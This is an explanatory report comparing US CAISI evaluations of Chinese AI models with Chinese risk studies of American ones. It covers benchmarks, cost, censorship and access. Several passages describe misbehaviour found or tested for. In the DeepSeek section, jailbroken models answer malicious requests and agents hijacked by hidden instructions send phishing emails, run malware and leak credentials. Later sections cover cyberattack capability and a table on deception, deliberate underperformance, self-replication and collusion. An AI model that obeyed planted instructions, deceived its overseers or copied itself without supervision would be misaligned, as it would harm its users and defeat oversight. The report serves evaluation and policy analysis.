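# US and Chinese public evaluations of each other's AI models as a form of information exchange

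## What are these evaluations, and who carries them out?

US government testers publish evaluations of AI models made in China, and Chinese laboratories and institutes publish risk studies that cover American models. Neither side asks the other's permission. The two governments have no known routine for sharing test results, so published reports are one of the few ways each can learn how the other's specialists rate its own companies' models.

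A unilateral public evaluation is a test of another country's AI model that someone runs and publishes without the cooperation of the model's developer or government. In an early example from 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 sets of tests, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

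These evaluations differ from a developer's own safety report, whose writers have full access to the model but also choose which results to publish. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open model from a Beijing company, lists the developer's figures alongside CAISI's own. It includes no developer figures for cyberattack skills, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, because Z.ai had published none.

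A structured exchange is an arrangement in which two governments or their institutes agree to share test methods, results or notices of incidents. The US has something like this with Britain. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. No Chinese institute took part in the testing, so to China the result looks like any other foreign evaluation.

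### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA-Diamond, for instance, consists of multiple-choice science questions that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Because anyone can download the questions, they may be in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. A held-out benchmark avoids this problem because its makers keep the questions private. CAISI has one called PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and then pass hidden checks.

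The choice of benchmarks affects the results a good deal. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on benchmarks it had chosen before seeing any scores, including some non-public tests. The model performed like an American one released eight months earlier. The results DeepSeek itself selected put the model level with American models about two months old.

Those eight months are a capability lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival that performs equally well. To calculate it, CAISI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one number using item response theory (IRT), a method from the statistics of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI then computes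 the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the scale in the GLM-5.2 assessment, 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of some difficulty (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points stronger should solve about 91% of them (10 to 1). The method makes the strong assumption that a single ability explains performance on every task, even though some models excel at mathematics and do worse at long programming jobs. CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber tasks.

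The tests described so far measure capability, or what a model can do. Other tests measure what it refuses to do. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and they can add separate filters that block a question or an answer. A model's capability doesn't determine how strong these safeguards are, so testers need to measure the two separately.

CAISI used one set of tasks, ExploitBench, to measure both capability and refusal in GLM-5.2. ExploitBench contains 41 security flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. To measure capability, CAISI counted how many stages of a full attack the model reached. To measure refusal, it ran ten of the tasks and counted how many messages, out of 300, the model completed before it or its filters stopped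 the work. GLM-5.2 never stopped, but it refused most of a separate set of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. Whether a model refuses to help with cyberattacks therefore depends heavily on how the tester phrases the request.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one. It also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a model can agree to help and then produce nothing useful. CAISI's biology test also scores compliance and detail, but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts against a model as much as a correct one.

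An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as email on someone's behalf. It is hijacked when it reads a message or document containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follows those instead of its user's, so hijacking doesn't require a malicious user. CAISI tests for this in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It first tries publicly available attacks, then uses an automated system that keeps searching for attacks suited to the particular model. In the 2025 DeepSeek tests, hijacked agents in the simulation sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

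### The American tester

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in late 2023. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the new name and a "pro-innovation, pro-science" purpose. The centre remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. It therefore works with American developers but tests Chinese models without working with their developers.

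CAISI's instruction to test Chinese models comes from the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan told CAISI to research and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", wording that the congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quoted in full in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. This instruction is narrower than what CAISI went on to do, but the plan also gave CAISI wider tasks, including assessing the capabilities of US and rival systems and the security weaknesses of foreign ones. By August 2026 Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was complaining that CAISI had stopped publishing its censorship results.

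CAISI is not an independent laboratory. When it released the DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The intended readers are also mostly American, and anything Chinese engineers learn is a by-product. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the US economy, and the Office of Senator Ted Budd, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), valued CAISI's work because it helps American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

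Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote because the reports seemed likely to stop. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Later that month, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI still published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. By 8 November, however, the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and was answering informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its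 British counterpart's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though it issued its evaluations of Chinese models as CAISI.

### The Chinese testers

China has no single equivalent. The body that presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), does no testing of its own. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, launched in February 2025 mainly to represent China in international discussions and to advise the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and its listed address is at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leaders say the government supports it, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but the exact relationship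 is unclear.

CnAISDA's members do the testing, and some are closer to the state than others. The closest is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked institutions written before CnAISDA existed, describes CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng. Its tests cover gender bias, violent content, "public order and morality", and "appeals for rights" in a model's answers. The last of these may reflect worry about loss of control. Companies probably take part largely because a high score helps them sell.

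Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) are government-backed research institutions. The Shanghai laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform, and its researchers created SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark whose topics include help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. BAAI has its own testing platform, FlagEval. Both institutions exist largely to advance Chinese AI, and BAAI develops large models itself, so they have a stake in the industry whose models they evaluate. CAISI builds no competing models, though its parent department promotes American ones.

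Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, is the furthest from the state. It describes its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform as independent. Its newsletter, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, reports that the platform's second version launched on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping attended that conference. In 2024, Concordia AI and CAICT issued a joint call for examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risks. Although Concordia AI is outside the government, it works alongside it, and a foreign reader has no simple way to tell how far its conclusions match official views.

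A CAISI report is a government document, while a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory is research from a state-backed institution and does not necessarily reflect the Chinese government's position. An American official who treats the paper as a message from Beijing may be reading too much into it.

### Unequal access

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are closed, so American testers generally have much more access to the Chinese models they evaluate than Chinese testers have to the American ones.

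CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. Because it sent nothing to Z.ai, the company could not watch the tests, copy the private questions or change the model partway through. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. It acknowledged that Z.ai's own online service may behave differently, especially on safeguards, so the results describe how the model behaves when a company hosts it itself. They also understate the scope for misuse, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the trained refusals.

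Testers in China can examine a closed American model only by sending questions to the company's servers or to a reseller, and this access is partly blocked. OpenAI began blocking requests from mainland China to its programming interface in July 2024. Anthropic does not offer its Claude models there, and in September 2025 it extended the exclusion to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. Chinese testers can freely download American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the House committee concluded that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

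Even without those restrictions, the two sides would have access to different versions of the US models. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that had the surrounding filters switched off and are not available to the public. If the public version fails a dangerous task, a Chinese tester may be unable to tell whether the model lacked the skill or a filter blocked it.

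The American advantage lasts only as long as Chinese companies keep releasing weights. China introduced new export controls on AI in autumn 2026, though Concordia AI judged in its October newsletter that they would not end open-weight releases.

### What the evaluations might do

Publications like these could inform the other side, provoke it, or substitute for a structured exchange. One report may do more than one of these, since the engineers and diplomats who read it want different things from it.

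If a developer or regulator cites a foreign result, reproduces it, or adopts the test, that is better evidence that the evaluation informed someone than an improvement in the next model. Developers fix weaknesses for their own reasons, so improvement alone is not enough. But the publication probably contributed if a company improved on the weakness that foreign testers had published and not on others, or if rivals that nobody had tested did not improve.

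Official denunciations would be evidence that an evaluation had provoked the other side. Stronger evidence would be actions that also hurt the side taking them, such as closing off access or publishing less. A technical rebuttal is harder to classify, but someone who disputes a test's settings has at least read the evaluation, which is closer to being informed than to taking offence.

Public reports could substitute for an exchange in two ways. Officials might use the other side's reports for some of the purposes an exchange would serve, such as checking a claim or preparing for a meeting, or they might cite those reports as a reason not to set up an agreed channel. The two governments opened an AI dialogue in May 2026, while CAISI was still publishing, so the reports did not prevent talks. As a rough test, if CAISI's reports had been substituting for an exchange, interest in an agreed channel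 should have grown after CAISI later stopped publishing. But so much else happened in AI that autumn that it would be hard to attribute any change to the lack of reports.

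## What have US government evaluations of Chinese models found?

CAISI published at least six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026, one of them jointly with UK AISI. In the first five, the Chinese models trailed the strongest American ones. The gap was usually widest on cyberattacks and long programming tasks and narrowest on exam-style questions. The first evaluation also covered price, political bias and popularity, but by the summer of 2026 CAISI was concentrating on cyberattacks and safeguards.

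### DeepSeek, September 2025

The first evaluation compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. V3.1 was the best of the DeepSeek models, and NIST reported that the best American model beat it on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

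CAISI republished many of the scores two months later, when it tested a model from Moonshot AI. They show that DeepSeek's V3.1 was close to US models on exam questions but far behind on tasks that take many steps. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, V3.1 scored 89% and Opus 4 scored 90.2%. On Cybench, a collection of problems from hacking competitions, V3.1 solved 40% and GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

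Only one of the four American models, gpt-oss, was open-weight. It did worse than V3.1 on six of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's later table and better on the two cybersecurity benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" therefore fits the comparison with GPT-5 much better than the one with gpt-oss. The gpt-oss comparison matters more to a company that wants to run a model on its own computers. DeepSeek was also improving quickly. R1, released in January 2025, solved 25.4% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, and V3.1, released that August, solved 54.8%.

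CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's to reach a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. A model with a low price per word can still cost more overall if it writes more words to solve the same problem.

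For the headline security results, CAISI used R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. NIST's announcement gave this ratio without the underlying rates, which could be, for example, 60% and 5% or 12% and 1%. The jailbreak result is easier to interpret. When CAISI used one common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

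CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted the inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in their answers. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American models. This test relies more on judgement than the hijacking test because someone has to decide which political statements are misleading, while it is clear whether an agent sent the phishing email.

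CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, though NIST still listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. NIST's key findings did not cover biological weapons or whether the models might deceive users.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The next two evaluations were shorter, and neither reported any hijacking or jailbreak tests. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month on eight benchmarks and published the results on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on V3.1.

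Kimi K2 Thinking's results varied by benchmark. It solved 40% of Cybench, the same as V3.1, but did better than V3.1 on CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark (50.5% against 36.7%). On SMT 2025, a set of problems from a Stanford mathematics competition, it had the highest score in the table, 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%. The test has 58 problems, so this lead amounts to less than one problem. On SWE-Bench Verified it solved 56.2%, about ten points below Opus 4, which was already six months old. It beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks.

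CAISI repeated its censorship test with more questions and in four languages. Each model's score was the average share of Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26%, level with R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English and showed very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI warned that the new scores were not comparable with September's because the questions had changed.

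Few people were using the model a month after its release. It had been downloaded from Hugging Face a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. CAISI reported no cost comparison.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, covered only capability and cost. CAISI compared the model with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks in five fields, giving each field equal weight, and found that it was eight months behind the American frontier.

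Most of V4 Pro's deficit against GPT-5.5 came from three tests. It trailed by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult hacking challenges, by 34 on PortBench and by 33 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. On the other six benchmarks the gap was never more than seven points, and on one mathematics test the two models were level. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are held-out, so memorised answers may have helped V4 Pro on the public benchmarks. But these two tests are also harder, which leaves more room for scores to differ, so memorisation may not fully explain the pattern. CAISI ran only some of the hacking challenges and used IRT to estimate results on the rest.

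On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5 has roughly 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

These scores also depend on how many tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) CAISI let the models use. A model got no credit for a problem that it would have needed more tokens to solve. CAISI gave each model the same simple agent software and the same token budget. The budget was a million tokens for PortBench and the hacking challenges and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. Tokens that a model read counted for less than tokens it wrote.

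This time, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI used only that model for the cost comparison because it ruled out American models that were much weaker on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. V4 Pro's costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, counting only tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but less for output and only about a fifth as much for input that its system had already processed. Agents reread the same material at every step, so a discount on repeated input can save a lot.

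### GLM-5.2, July 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities to be level with those of GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2, and its cyber capabilities to be level with those of Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2.

The full assessment by CAISI included these scores, in percent:

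| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on Chrome's V8 engine) | 21.4 | not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
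| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

CAISI called GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. The caution makes sense because, outside the cyber tests, its scores are so close to V4 Pro's that the differences could be chance. All the models score around 95% or more on the mathematics tests, so those tests no longer distinguish between them.

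CAISI made some choices that helped GLM-5.2 or at least matched how Z.ai runs it. For mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also tested the compressed version of the model that Z.ai appears to offer customers. Even so, CAISI disagreed with Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6.

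GLM-5.2's security results were better than DeepSeek's had been. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against it. CAISI's automated attack system needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack the other open-weight models, but fewer than for the closed American ones. The automated test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so it is weaker evidence than the test of public attacks. The comparison models included DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which partly made up for the lack of security tests in the May evaluation.

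GLM-5.2 mostly kept refusing openly malicious cyber requests even when CAISI added the most effective of its public jailbreaks, but it never refused attack-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker would have gained little from them. Ten months earlier, DeepSeek's R1-0528 had answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. The two tests used different questions, so the figures don't form a trend, but GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese open-weight model need not be that easy to manipulate.

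In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. Part of the difference from the American models may come from filters rather than training. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, but it tested GLM-5.2 without any, because someone who downloads the weights gets none. A business that hosts GLM-5.2 could add a filter to block more of these questions. CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and it reported nothing on cost, censorship or downloads.

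UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 for its Frontier AI Trends Report and reached a similar conclusion about its cyber skills. It found that the model matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on others, which puts it four to seven months behind. Because UK AISI ran its own tests, the agreement makes CAISI's estimate more credible.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment on 23 July. They ran only a selection of cyber tests, citing the specifics of the model's hosting. The weights weren't out yet, so the evaluators presumably had to use somebody else's servers.

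On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The strongest American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), a South China Morning Post article that noted these models were unnamed. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models achieved it on 20 on average.

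The size of the gap depends heavily on which American models are compared. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the unnamed leaders but only six to nine points behind two American models already on the market, Opus 4.8 (38.1%) and GPT-5.5 (40.7%). Those two scores come from the GLM-5.2 assessment, for which CAISI tested both models with their filters off. Scores from the two reports may not be fully comparable, because GLM-5.2 itself scored 21.4% in the first and 24% in the second, and the institutes didn't explain the change.

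The other main test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Reaching step 17 is probably less than half the work, since TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* pointed out that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge.

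Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already done this, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. One success in ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but it does prove that the model can finish the attack. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that a real network would usually be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had deliberately left open.

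Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, so its low scores reflect limited skill rather than refusals. The timing also mattered because, while Moonshot alone controlled the model, it could still add filters or cut off a suspicious user. It would lose that control over anyone who downloaded the weights.

The institutes published nothing on Kimi K3's general capabilities, biology safeguards, hijacking, cost or censorship. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

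### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The July results went out of date quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that cyber capability had developed faster than it expected. The company had kept GLM-5.2's base model and changed only the later stages of training. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported Z.ai's own figures, which put GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's score is more than double GLM-5.2's and close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview.

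CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September and ranked the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports this ranking along with tests by Anthropic researchers. They used simple techniques that got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. This looks much worse than CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was moderately robust to public jailbreaks, but both the models and the tests differed. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, so its result carries less weight than a government one would.

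The House Homeland Security Committee concluded from such findings that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cited an American developer's report that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, a gap of about four months. CAISI had found the same gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. By this rough count, the lag barely changed over the summer, but the abilities that Chinese models gained after that lag had become much more dangerous.

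Models that lag behind the American frontier can still do damage, and the size of the lag is a poor guide to whether a model can break into a real network. The committee cited public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in late September and early October had used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

In October, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents as the company's most capable open-weight model. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. No CAISI evaluation of the model was publicly known by early December, so there is no public US government result showing how well the limits work.

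### How the scope and wording changed

The first five evaluations covered very different ground:

| Models and publication date | Capability tests | Cost | Hijacking | Safeguards | Censorship | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 13 benchmarks | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 8 benchmarks | no | no | no | yes | yes |
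| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 9 benchmarks | yes | no | no | no | no |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 9 benchmarks | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 2 cyber tests | no | no | cyber only | no | no |

Cyber capability is the only subject covered in all five reports, and CAISI changed how it tested it. It used Cybench and CVE-Bench in 2025, then moved to harder hacking challenges and ExploitBench. This kept the tests useful as models improved, but readers can't compare raw scores on one test from R1 through Kimi K3. The combined IRT scale partly solves this problem for capability. There is no equivalent for hijacking, safeguards or censorship, so readers can't tell from the reports whether Chinese models in general became safer over the year.

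Attention to cyberattacks grew after April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared and UK AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen. Those jumps raised the question of how soon anyone would be able to download a model with similar skills, which the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports help to answer. It is less clear why CAISI dropped the censorship scores from the three reports it published between May and July 2026. It gave no reason, although the White House's AI plan had specifically asked for that research.

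The language also became plainer. In September 2025, NIST used the phrase "shortcomings and risks" in its headline, and Lutnick described the work as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". In December, CAISI wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking showed growing depth in China's AI sector. The 2026 reports have neutral titles and no statements from politicians. CAISI called GLM-5.2's security "mixed", qualified its main judgements with "probably" and reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival on most tests. Its background notes on Z.ai cover the company's founding, stock-market listing and revenue, but omit that CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, has Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names.

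Some of this contrast comes from the type of document. The harshest language of 2025 was in a press announcement, while the technical report behind it had the plain title *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. The change also began too early to be explained by relations between the governments, since the Kimi K2 Thinking report came out five months before the two countries opened their AI dialogue. CAISI still measured Chinese models mainly by how far they trailed American ones, so even the neutral later reports were part of a competition.

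None of the five reports included results on whether a model would deceive its operators, resist being shut down or behave differently when it recognised a test. In November 2026, the House committee found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. CAISI's tests cover only situations its testers chose, so they would probably not reveal harmful behaviour that appeared only under rare conditions.

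## What have Chinese studies of Western models found?

Chinese researchers usually test American models in large batches alongside Chinese ones to find out how dangerous frontier models in general have become. In mid-2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory found that DeepSeek's best model was about as good at hacking as the American models in its sample. Later that year, Concordia AI found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the most reliable safeguards. CAICT, the tester closest to the Chinese government, named only Chinese developers when it evaluated coding models and named no developers in a later account of AI agents that attacked real systems.

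### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. The framework sets two thresholds for each risk. The red line is an outcome the authors consider intolerable, and the yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome and so serves as an early warning. A model that stays below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should stop developing or deploying it until the risk is under control.

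The laboratory draws these lines by looking at where people would use a model, who might misuse it and what it can do. For hacking, it imagined a moderately skilled criminal who uses an AI agent to exploit known security flaws faster. The agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off test computer, with standard hacking tools and internet access.

The July 2025 report covers seven areas of risk:

| Area | What the tests looked for | Result |
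|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking challenges, carrying out attacks unaided | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Correcting laboratory protocols, hazardous knowledge, refusing harmful questions | Most models may be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
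| Uncontrolled AI research | Seeming to follow a goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together on a fraud | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The biology result is the least certain, because the laboratory said only that it couldn't rule out the yellow zone. It said a firmer claim would need more detailed work on how an attack might happen. It assigned no zone for collusion because that risk depends on more than the abilities of a single model. It also warned that newly released models were gradually scoring worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

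The sample had 18 models, all available by 10 July 2025. Nine were American (from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), eight were Chinese (from DeepSeek and Alibaba), and one was French (from Mistral). The laboratory chose them to vary in size, openness, generation and reasoning ability. Nationality wasn't one of its criteria, and its list of models has no column for country. The main findings on deception and self-replication separate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from standard ones. The sample included both American and Chinese reasoning models.

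Shanghai AI Laboratory tested GPT-4o and o4-mini even though OpenAI had been blocking requests from mainland China for a year. It reported reaching all the closed models through their developers' official APIs. It ran most of the open-weight models on its own eight GPUs, but used vendors' services for DeepSeek's models and the largest Llama.

### How the American models did at hacking

The laboratory's main hacking test was Cybench, which CAISI also used in its 2025 evaluations. Each of its 40 tasks hides a short piece of text, called a flag, that the model must find by breaking into a system. The laboratory gave each model a brief description of the task, up to 30 messages and three chances to submit the flag, and ran each task once. It also gave the models several large sets of questions about computer security, including CyberMetric and SecEval. These are some of the scores, in percent:

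| Model | Country | Cybench | CyberMetric | SecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | China | 25.0 | 94.6 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning off) | US | 22.5 | 94.6 | 78.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 22.5 | 93.0 | 76.2 |
| o4-mini | US | 22.5 | 90.3 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 20.0 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o | US | 17.5 | 90.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 17.5 | 88.4 | 74.7 |
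| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | China | 10.0 | 89.5 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 7.5 | 88.5 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 2.5 | 88.8 | 70.1 |

DeepSeek's R1-0528 came first with ten of the 40 tasks solved, but the next three models each solved nine. Each model tried each task only once, so this is effectively a tie. The American open-weight models did badly. Llama 3.1 405B solved one task, although it had about as much security knowledge as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved eight. Reasoning made a bigger difference than knowledge. Qwen3-32B solved two tasks with reasoning switched off and seven with it on.

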